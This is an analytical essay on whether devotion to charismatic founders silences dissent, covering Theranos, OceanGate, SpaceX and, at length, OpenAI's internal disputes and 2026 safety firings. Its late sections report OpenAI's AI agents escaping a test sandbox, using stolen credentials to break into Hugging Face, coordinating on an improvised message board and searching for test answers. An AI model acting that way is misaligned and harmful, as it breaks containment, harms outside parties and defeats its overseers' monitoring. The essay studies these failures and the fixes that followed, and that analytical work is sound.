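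Two federal agencies investigated the Titan implosion and emphasized different causes. The NTSB blamed an "inadequate engineering process", according to ABC News' *NTSB blames OceanGate's 'inadequate engineering process' for Titan implosion in final report* (2025). *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* (Fatimah, 2025) reports that the agency found OceanGate hadn't tested the Titan adequately and didn't know it was damaged. The Coast Guard focused more on people's conduct. BBC's *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report* lists "critically flawed" safety practices and a "toxic" workplace culture among its main findings. Coast Guard investigators concluded that OceanGate had fired senior staff and used the threat of dismissal to discourage others from raising safety concerns. They also found that Rush had ignored repeated warnings, according to *Titan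 submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025). Michigan Public (2025) reported that he would probably have faced criminal charges if he had survived.

These explanations are compatible, because a company that drives out the technical staff most critical of it may have nobody left who can interpret a worrying graph. This link is an inference, since Lochridge left four years before dive 80 and might have misread the data too.

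The founder's promise and the company's response to warnings were more closely linked at OceanGate than at Theranos. Rush presented safety rules as the obstacle, so an employee who asked for outside certification was asking for what Rush had founded the company to escape. Rush also seems to have believed what he said, because he risked his life piloting the Titan himself, whereas Holmes deceived people about a device she knew was failing. Yet both got rid of the people who disagreed, so a founder's sincerity is little reassurance to staff or customers. Lochridge gave a less flattering account of the motive, testifying that the whole idea behind the company was to make money.

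### SpaceX

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and wants it to settle Mars so that humanity can survive a disaster on Earth. Reuters (2023) examined how this goal had affected the people building the rockets. It interviewed more than three dozen people, including more than two dozen current or former employees, and obtained injury logs that companies normally keep private. It documented at least 600 injuries since 2014, including eight accidents that led to amputations. It also uncovered the death of Lonnie LeBlanc, who was thrown from a trailer when a gust of wind hit the foam insulation it was carrying. He had been sitting on the insulation to hold it down because his team had no straps.

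More than a dozen current and former employees interviewed by Reuters blamed SpaceX's lax safety partly on Musk's disdain for bureaucracy and partly on the belief that the company was on an urgent quest to save humanity. Tom Moline, a former senior engineer, said the company used this mission to justify "casting aside anything that could stand in the way". These accounts carry more weight than an outsider's guess about motives because they are firsthand. But some of the employees, including Moline, had lost their jobs there, and Reuters didn't survey a random sample of staff. Chris Cunnington, another former engineer, thought SpaceX had struck a good balance between speed and safety.

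The clearest example of an ignored warning comes from SpaceX's factory in Hawthorne, California. For at least a year before an accident there in January 2022, staff had told senior managers that crews were pressure-testing engines without protective barriers or clearing people from the area. Testing staff wrote a new training program, but managers rejected it because it would cause delays. Managers also told engineers to test individual parts less, in response to Musk's demands for faster progress. The reduced testing still revealed a flaw in one engine cover, and engineers redesigned it, but SpaceX ran a pressure test before the new cover was ready. The old one flew off and fractured the skull of Francisco Cabada, a technician, who was still in a coma nearly two years later.

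After the accident, SpaceX fired the engineer responsible for the cover and a manager on the same team. It told California's safety regulator that it trained its staff extensively and could not reasonably have foreseen the failure. It also argued that "responsible engineers" were accountable for the safety of their own parts. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, called this argument "ludicrous", because the law makes the employer responsible.

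SpaceX didn't respond to Reuters, but former executives offered a partial defense. One said Musk took safety concerns seriously when employees were willing to go "toe-to-toe" with him, which would be hard for a new welder to do. Another said Musk was bothered when workers got hurt but thought they should look after their own safety.

The most explicit use of the mission against critics came at SpaceX, over a different complaint. In 2022 the company fired nine employees, including Moline, over an open letter that hundreds of people eventually signed. The letter objected to Musk's flippant public replies to sexual harassment allegations, which he denied, and to managers who dismissed employees' concerns and enforced discipline unevenly. Moline says Gwynne Shotwell, the chief operating officer, told him he was losing his job for distracting people from getting to Mars. She had also emailed several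 of the critics, telling them to focus on their jobs and the mission. TechCrunch's *SpaceX faces lawsuits over alleged retaliation for safety concerns* reports that two former employees sued the company in 2025 over such alleged retaliation.

Injury statistics can help check these personal accounts. In 2022, makers of missiles and space vehicles averaged 0.8 injuries or illnesses per 100 workers, and Reuters calculated rates for SpaceX.

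| Site | Main work | Injuries or illnesses per 100 workers, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Brownsville, Texas (now Starbase) | Building, testing and launching Starship | 4.8 |
| McGregor, Texas | Rocket testing | 2.7 |
| Hawthorne, California | Manufacturing | 1.8 |
| Redmond, Washington | Satellites | 0.8 |

The Brownsville injury rate rose to 5.9 in 2023, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Injury rates for Musk's SpaceX exceed industry average for second year* (2024). In 2024 it was 4.27, which TechCrunch's *SpaceX worker injury rates at Starbase outpace industry rivals* (2025) puts at almost six times the average for comparable manufacturers. In 2025 it was still more than five times the average, according to the Texas Observer's *Worker's Death at SpaceX Factory Followed Hundreds of Injuries in Recent Years*. The worker was Jose Luis Bautista, a 25-year-old contractor who fell about 50 feet at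 Starbase in May 2026 when a steel beam came loose. Publicity alone evidently didn't bring the site's injury rate down to the industry's level.

All four sites had the same founder and the same story, but their injury rates differed sixfold, so the story can't fully explain them. Starbase is the center of the Mars program, which fits the claim that the mission weakens safety. But it also does some of the most dangerous work, including launching rockets, so comparing it with ordinary factories is a little unfair. Former executives told Reuters that SpaceX's leaders made a similar argument and also pointed to the company's young workforce. I expect these factors explain some of the gap, but they don't explain why managers turned down a training program.

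An average injury rate doesn't prove that managers listen, either. *SpaceX fights $6,000 WA fine for toxic exposure* (Ford, 2026) reports that workers at the Redmond site filed dozens of internal complaints about symptoms they blamed on chemicals from a neighboring production lab. SpaceX was still contesting the state's fine in November 2026. Such complaints aren't always right. After workers at another Redmond building complained about paint thinners in 2021, an outside firm measured levels well below the legal limits (InvestigateWest, *A Starlink lab exposed unsuspecting workers to toxic chemicals*).

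SpaceX's rockets have a much better safety record than its workplaces. Its main rocket, the Falcon 9, flew more than 300 missions in a row without a failure between January 2017 and July 2024, and it has carried astronauts for NASA since 2020. A company that was careless about everything could not have done this. SpaceX takes a different approach with Starship, the rocket meant for Mars, flying prototypes that it expects to lose and learning from the failures.

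One likely reason for the contrast is that losing a crew or satellite could have cost SpaceX far more money than injuring a worker. NASA had paid the company $11.8 billion by late 2023, and such a loss would have put contracts like these at risk. State and federal regulators had fined it a total of $50,836 for one death and seven serious safety incidents. SpaceX's mission may also have contributed, since a Falcon 9 explosion delays the journey to Mars far more than a welder's crushed hand does. An AI company could similarly test its models thoroughly for the catastrophes in its founder's story but neglect more ordinary harms.

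### Why failed companies are weak evidence

Tourish had earlier taken much the same approach to Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after hiding its debts. *Charismatic leadership and corporate cultism at Enron* (Tourish and Vatcha, 2005) argues that the company's leaders, Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, promoted an all-embracing vision, recruited people in a way that resembled religious conversion, and eliminated dissent. The similarity to Theranos is striking, but researchers chose both companies because they had failed.

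Choosing cases this way can create a false pattern. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 startups have charismatic founders, and that 5% of startups end in scandal whether or not the founder is charismatic. Then 10 of the scandals involve charismatic founders and 40 don't. Charismatic founders make better stories, so journalists write books about 8 of the 10 and only 4 of the 40. Someone who reads all 12 books will find a charismatic founder in two-thirds of them and may conclude that charisma is dangerous, even though it has no effect in this example.

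Failure also changes how people remember a company. In *Attribution of the "Causes" of Performance* (1975), the organizational psychologist Barry Staw had groups of business students forecast a company's sales and earnings. He then told some groups they had done well and others they had done badly, regardless of their actual results. Students who thought their group had succeeded remembered it as more cohesive and more open to change. Former employees of a disgraced company may similarly, without lying, remember more intimidation than they noticed at the time.

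Documents from before the failure are less prone to this problem. Lochridge wrote his inspection report five years before the Titan imploded, and Reuters reviewed a document supporting the account of the rejected training program. Such records show that leaders received specific warnings and went ahead anyway, but not that a less charismatic leader would have stopped. Many managers without charisma have ignored engineers too, and nobody measured how charismatic Holmes, Rush or Musk was before their companies got into trouble.

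The missing cases are charismatic founders whose companies did well. Holmes modeled her public image on Steve Jobs, whose products worked. A contributor to the International Leadership Association's *Leadership for the Greater Good* asks whether we would consider Holmes unethical if her engineers had solved the technical problems. We probably should, since she would still have lied to investors and exposed patients to unreliable tests in the meantime, but far fewer people would have looked for the evidence.

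Southwest Airlines is a useful counterexample because a mistake in its industry can kill hundreds of people. Its co-founder Herb Kelleher was famous for his charisma and his employees' devotion to him, yet the airline, which began flying in 1971, did not lose a passenger in an accident until 2018. Kelleher also worked under a regulator that could ground his planes, while Holmes and Rush largely avoided such oversight. Even so, in 2008 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a $10.2 million fine because Southwest had flown dozens of planes without required inspections for cracks.

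## Has loyalty to founder and mission silenced dissent at OpenAI?

OpenAI has not collapsed, so hindsight has probably distorted its employees' memories less than those of Theranos or OceanGate employees. Since 2020, OpenAI's critics have founded a rival company, removed the chief executive for five days and published several open letters, but most of them went public only when they were leaving or had already left. Devotion to Altman or to the mission may have kept them quiet until then, or they may have had more ordinary reasons.

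In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organization gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, and Hirschman expected this to produce more complaints, because people who plan to stay have a reason to fix what is wrong. He thought complaints worked best when the people making them might still leave. But he also described loyalists who don't notice or won't admit that their organization is getting worse, and critics of charismatic founders have these loyalists in mind.

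### The departures of 2020

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's early disputes comes from an April 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in *The New Yorker*. They conducted more than 100 interviews, according to The Trichordist's *@RonanFarrow and @AndrewMarantz*. Tech Brew reports that they also obtained memos Sutskever had compiled and more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took while at OpenAI. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi quotes the article at length and judges it mostly fair, though inclined to make things look suspicious.

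An early episode shows that dissent can work when employees might leave. Executives were considering a plan to make national governments compete to fund OpenAI. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, said Brockman wanted to make it dangerous for any country not to pay. Several employees talked about quitting, and the executives dropped the plan. Page Hedley, who had been appalled by it, thought Altman always gave more weight to losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says he wasn't serious about the idea.

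Amodei's objections went less well. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with any project that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help it instead. In 2019, as Microsoft prepared to invest, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this promise at the top, and Altman agreed to it. By Amodei's account, he then found that the contract let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with any such project. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made another colleague confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

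Months later, according to Amodei's notes, Altman told him and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied making the accusation. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior". The Amodeis left in 2020 to found Anthropic.

The board's records may also have omitted a director's dissent. Holden Karnofsky, who is Amodei's brother-in-law, objected that OpenAI's new corporate structure undervalued the nonprofit that controlled it. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, but the minutes record an abstention. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

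In this account, Amodei objected repeatedly and in person because he took the company's stated mission literally, and nobody kept quiet out of reverence for Altman. If Amodei's notes are accurate, the trouble came afterward, when Altman agreed to a demand and then accepted a contract that undid it. Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors and has an obvious interest in this version, although he wrote the notes while he still worked at OpenAI.

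### Altman's dismissal and return

In 2023 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, assembled about 70 pages of Slack messages to show the board's outside directors why Altman and Brockman shouldn't run the company. One memo began with a list of alleged patterns in Altman's behavior, starting with "Lying". thezvi says Sutskever was so afraid of Altman that he sent the material as disappearing messages. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

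One of the best-documented silences at OpenAI is that of Sutskever, a board member. He believed fervently in AGI, but he held back because he expected to lose.

On November 17, 2023, the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave the public and staff almost no detail. On a call afterward, the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception, and people on the call remember him answering, "I can't change my personality." He doesn't recall saying this. Within three days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman. By November 22, Altman had a deal to return, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving the board.

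Employees had a financial reason to sign the letter, apart from any devotion to their leader. They were about to sell some of their shares to Thrive Capital, an investment firm, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. The firing put the sale in doubt. If the deal fell through and the price went back down, an employee whose shares had been worth $1 million at the old price stood to lose about $2 million in gains.

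| What happened | If staff were devoted to Altman | If staff were protecting the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| More than nine in ten employees signed | Expected | Expected |
| Sutskever signed three days after helping to fire Altman | Hard to explain | Possible, since he had a financial stake too |
| Signers threatened to leave for Microsoft, which could have made their shares nearly worthless | Expected | Makes sense mainly as a bluff |
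| Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, both signed and both left within a year | Hard to explain | Unsurprising once the sale had gone ahead |

Protecting jobs explains less than protecting shares. Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, so few signers had to fear unemployment.

Fear and loyalty to colleagues may also explain why employees backed Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired him, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that staff had come to believe the company would collapse unless he returned. She added that some were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner was defending her own decision, but her first point doesn't rest on her word alone, since employees threatened a collapse in their letter. Many employees also seem to have been loyal mainly to one another. Hundreds of them posted "OpenAI is nothing without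 its people", which doesn't mention Altman.

A count of signatures can't separate these motives. It would help to know whether new employees with few shares signed as readily as long-serving ones with many, or how many people signed only after their managers had. Without such data, the letter shows that almost everyone wanted Altman back that week, but not that they revered him.

In Hirschman's terms, the letter was voice backed by a threat of exit, as in the dispute over funding from governments, and it worked even faster. But this time the staff used it against the directors, whose job was to supervise the founder. An employee with doubts about Altman could reasonably have concluded that complaining to the directors would achieve little.

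The promised investigation probably didn't change that employee's mind. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that a law firm had found Altman's conduct did not require his removal, but the firm produced no written report. Altman said all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow and Marantz that this was "an absolute, outright lie". OpenAI has since become a for-profit company with a different board, and nearly all of that board's members are also directors of its nonprofit.

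### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they already owned, if they criticized the company. Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that month that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked the same loss. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to give up was about 85% of his family's net worth.

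Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision, should have, and was "genuinely embarrassed". *Vox* then published company documents from 2023 that contained such provisions and carried his signature. Executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove he knew. Within days OpenAI removed the terms from its standard paperwork and told former employees it would not enforce them, unless both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

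In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting problems to the government. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

The exit agreements are the clearest evidence of enforced silence in OpenAI's history, and they had nothing to do with charisma. OpenAI would not have needed to threaten former employees' savings if it could have counted on their devotion. The agreements also make it harder to interpret any lack of criticism from former employees before May 2024, because some may have been content and others may have been unwilling to risk their savings.

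### Superalignment and Jan Leike

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and the company promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. According to thezvi, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that the actual share was between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of the team's share was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it saved the better hardware for products that made money.

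The two percentages are not quite comparable, because OpenAI promised a fifth of what it had in mid-2023, while the four people described a share of everything the company had while the team existed. If the total had doubled, the full promise would have come to 10% of it. The announcement also said the 20% was for use "over the next four years". On a reading very generous to OpenAI, the team was due a quarter of its allotment each year, which would be 5% of the 2023 total or 2.5% of a doubled one. The team reportedly got even less than that. When Leike complained to Murati about the shortfall, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic, which makes the generous reading hard to believe.

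Leike resigned in May 2024, just after Sutskever did. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" said in 2026 that the company's current alignment team was one of its largest research programs and among those with the most computing power.

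Leike also told the colleagues he was leaving to "learn to feel the AGI", a phrase Sutskever had once led them in chanting. He meant that they should act with a seriousness that suited what they were building. His belief in the mission was part of why he objected.

The same belief may have delayed his departure, however. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that the superalignment promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". A researcher who thinks the company is about to spend heavily on safety has good reason to stay and to raise any disappointment privately. This is close to what Hirschman expected of loyal members, except that the promise seems to have given the company more time without leading to much improvement.

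### From anonymous warnings to open ones

In June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them much, because those laws mostly cover illegal acts and many AI risks weren't regulated. They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, set up an anonymous way to report risks to directors and regulators, support open criticism, and not punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

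All four signers of the protest letter who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while five of the seven who had left gave theirs. The four may have feared for their jobs, their shares or their friendships, and the letter doesn't show which. Devotion is a less likely reason, because people who keep quiet out of devotion don't usually sign protest letters, even anonymously. OpenAI responded that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

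By July 2026 many more employees were willing to speak in public. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signers included 394 OpenAI employees, among them the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who signed under his own name. They had less to fear than the four people who signed anonymously in 2024. The statement attributes the danger to competition and criticizes no company, so a signer could fully agree with it and still support the chief executive.

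Since January 2026, a California statute has also protected certain AI safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to superiors who can act on them.

### What the *New Yorker* investigation adds

Farrow and Marantz acknowledge that no single document proves serious wrongdoing. They describe the memos and notes as an accumulation of alleged deceptions by Altman, many of them minor, such as offering the same job to two people. Some directors still concluded from them that Altman couldn't be trusted with a technology this important, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

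These documents are relevant to the question of silence mainly because they stayed private for so long. Amodei and Sutskever, two of the most senior scientists at OpenAI, reached similar conclusions about Altman a few years apart, and neither published them. The evidence doesn't show why Amodei didn't. He may have thought a public quarrel would hurt his own new company, or he may simply have been discreet.

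One episode does suggest pressure against dissent. After Murati left to build her own AI company, Josh Kushner, the founder of Thrive Capital and an ally of Altman, called her. According to the article, he said he was "concerned about" her "reputation" and that former colleagues now saw her as an enemy. Kushner's representative said this account left out context, and Altman said he was unaware of the call. If it happened as described, senior people could expect to face consequences for criticizing Altman even after they left the company.

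Altman told the reporters that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff" but that OpenAI would keep running safety projects. When they asked whether his position required unusual integrity, he first said that many businesses could have a huge impact on society. He later said in a statement that his position did require it.

In the article, a board member also described Altman as having a strong desire to please people in any given interaction, which is a less familiar explanation for why objections had little effect. Someone who complained to him may well have left satisfied. Amodei got his charter promise and the superalignment team got its 20% pledge, but both took months to find out that little had changed. To outsiders, this would look like harmony, though nobody had been afraid or starstruck. The description comes from one unnamed director, and thezvi points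 out that plenty of people combine charm with a loose regard for the truth.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the end of September OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager.

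The parties agree that OpenAI fired the three researchers, but not on why. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed the three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). People who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* said the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI has not published evidence for either claim. It later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

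In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press. They say Korbak followed the company's policies at the time, in an unprecedented investigation for which managers were still writing the rules. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. He says he worked with directors and senior executives on this, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

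Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She also says she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, by Wang's account, OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing the executive's email. The company itself has not disclosed its specific reasons. Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. Balesni believes all three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

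Outsiders can't tell who is right. Companies have good reasons to keep personnel details private, and an AI company that can't trust its staff with secrets has a security problem. But a company that wanted to discourage contact with outside investigators could issue the same statements. Nothing published so far links the decision to Altman. Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him.

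The dismissals could silence people even if OpenAI was justified. Employees don't know what the three did wrong, so they can't tell which conversations with outsiders are still safe, and a cautious person will avoid all of them. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers have become afraid to speak, and they ask OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organizations. They are not neutral witnesses, and they name nobody who has kept quiet. But writing down the rules would take OpenAI little effort and would help even if the fear is exaggerated.

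The three sound as if they still believe in OpenAI. They write that its mission "has been central to our lives", and they end by repeating that OpenAI is nothing without its people, the line employees had used three years earlier, in November 2023, to get Altman back.

### Should critics leave?

On October 8, 2026, the day the researchers published their letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio advised people like them to quit. In an open letter (*Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, 2026), he argued that safety work inside the leading companies isn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race, though he admitted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also described his own past silence, saying that he had played down warnings about AI for years because he needed to believe that his life's work was harmless. This is a first-hand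 account of devotion impairing judgment, but he was devoted to his research rather than to a founder.

Bengio has a stake in the matter. His nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build safer AI, and his letter says that LawZero lacks time and "people like you".

Hirschman gave the classic objection to this advice. He noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could switch to trucks, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company has 100 safety researchers and 30 of them are willing to challenge a launch. If 20 of those 30 follow Bengio's advice and leave, and one in ten of their replacements is willing to object, the company has only 12 challengers. Managers would then hear less than half as much criticism, even though the public would hear more.

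OpenAI's history partly supports this objection. The people who left in 2020 were among the company's most forceful safety advocates, and they weren't there to take either side in November 2023. But Leike was still there in 2024 and had complained, and by his account it achieved very little.

Hirschman also pointed out that an official who resigns over a disastrous war still has to live with the war, whereas a customer who gives up on a bad railway no longer has to ride it. He thought officials facing this choice tended to stay too long because the worse things got, the surer they became that only their presence was preventing something worse. An AI researcher who expects a catastrophe is in the same position. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described colleagues there who thought everything might spiral out of control and had decided to keep their heads down and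 make their own work as safe as they could. Bengio quotes this as a kind of fatalism, though it could easily be mistaken for loyalty.

Resignations don't always remove dissent from a company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before to join METR, had planned to explain why later. Coxon's resignation prompted him to publish *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that week. As an outside evaluator, he can also keep questioning Anthropic, provided that it gives METR access. Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as an excuse to stop giving METR access.

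Whether a researcher should stay or quit therefore depends on their situation. Someone whose managers act on objections does more good by staying, and their objections carry more weight if they have a credible offer from elsewhere. Someone who has complained for a year without result has less to lose by quitting, and people may listen to them more once they are outside. Bengio doesn't distinguish between these cases in his advice. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit shortly before Bengio's letter appeared.

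### Which kinds of silence are documented?

OpenAI's contracts contained terms restricting what people could say. Altman apologized for the terms and the company withdrew them, but nobody knows how many people they kept quiet.

In a few documented cases, people at OpenAI kept silent to protect their careers or because they feared retaliation. Sutskever testified that he waited a year, and in 2024 four employees would warn the public only anonymously, although their motives are a guess. The only evidence so far that fear has spread since October 2026 is the word of the three people OpenAI dismissed.

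The idea that devotion kept OpenAI employees silent is only an inference. No current or former employee in this record admits to hiding a known hazard out of belief in Altman or the mission, though employees too awestruck to notice a problem would have nothing to admit. The most fervent believers, including Sutskever and Leike, were also among the most persistent objectors, as Hirschman would have predicted. The 2023 staff letter is the best candidate for an example of mass devotion, but it could well be explained by the signers' financial interests.

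The superalignment team would be a sensible place to look. Its members must have known for months that they weren't getting a fifth of the company's computing power, but the public heard about the shortage only when Leike resigned. Someone could ask each member why they waited and whether they had shares to sell at the time.

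## How have AI companies responded to warnings about flaws?

How a company handles a warning matters as much to safety as whether anyone gives one. Four dates make it easier to compare responses:

- First sign: someone at the company notices that something is wrong.
- Recognition: people with the power to act understand what it means.
- Repair: the company fixes the flaw, restricts the product or withdraws it.
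- Disclosure: the company tells regulators, the public or the people at risk.

A long gap between the first sign of a flaw and its recognition suggests that the people who could act on it aren't hearing about it or don't want to. If the gap comes between recognition and repair, they know about the flaw but have put something else first. Late disclosure may be concealment, but a company may also need time to fix a flaw that attackers could exploit.

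The first date is the hardest to settle, because investigators who search the logs after an accident find clues that nobody could reasonably have picked out at the time. A fair comparison therefore starts from the first sign that a person noticed, which may come weeks after the first trace in the logs.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to stay isolated, but they reached the internet and searched for the test's answers. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that dates the main events.

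| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | Work continued |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses, and resumed testing on July 7 |
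| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because nobody had noticed |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led investigators to connect OpenAI's models with the break-in | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI took about eight weeks after the first sign to recognize the problem. As late as July 17, the OpenAI staff who contacted Hugging Face evidently thought their company might be a victim. After OpenAI made the connection on July 20, it began containing the problem almost immediately and disclosed it publicly the next day.

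In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz takes a harsher view of the early signs. He writes that a team saw the agents communicating and decided not to interfere or tell anyone higher up. OpenAI has said only that the team observed the activity, and that its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. The team may have made that decision, or it may have assumed that somebody else already knew.

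The advice on June 27 is easier to defend than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping a test loses 10 hours of work, that a break-in would take 10,000 hours to deal with, and that one alert in 2,000 leads to a break-in. Stopping then saves 5 hours on average but loses 10, so it makes sense to let the test run. But someone who knew that agents had gone online without permission in May might put the chance at one in 200, and stopping would then save 50 hours on average. The on-call staff may have reasoned well from what they knew and still reached the wrong answer because they never learned what had been observed in May.

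At OpenAI, different people seem to have seen different warning signs, so there may have been no group that could get used to them. This differs a little from the usual explanation for missed warnings, the normalization of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*. In that process, people come to accept repeated warning signs as normal when no disaster follows. NASA's engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights that landed safely, and gradually began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In Westrum's terms, OpenAI's case looks more like that of a bureaucratic organization, which neglects its messengers, than a pathological one, which punishes them.

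OpenAI's new rules address this weakness. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, but under the new rule such a test would stop unless someone could show it was safe. OpenAI is also specifying who can halt a test and who can approve a restart. These changes are sensible and a good example of routinization, because they depend on written rules rather than an admired leader's judgment.

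### The emails to executives

Months before the intrusion, two OpenAI employees gave a much clearer warning. They emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a September *New York Times* investigation reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees told the *Times* that the company added no security measures in response.

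The *Times* had seen the messages, so this is stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the same investigation, adds that staff had spent months raising concerns about testing. They said the company either ignored them or acted too slowly each time.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took all security reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. He also said that OpenAI recognized it had to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development. His reply, as reported, doesn't explain the executives' emails.

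Later events suggest that the two employees were right about the weak point. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had systems for monitoring the models' written reasoning but did not run them on the tests involved. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate somewhat overstates how well monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI improved the system after learning what to look for. The published accounts don't show whether the employees had asked for this kind of monitoring.

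The new rules may not help the next person who writes such an email. They apply only after an employee or a computer detects a model misbehaving, so a rule for pausing a test after an alert has no effect if nobody has set up the alert. The two employees were reporting that the company might fail to detect misbehavior, which is a complaint about managers' priorities.

OpenAI responded even more slowly to broader complaints about security. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, cites five people familiar with the matter, who said some employees had raised concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff came to believe that management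 cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

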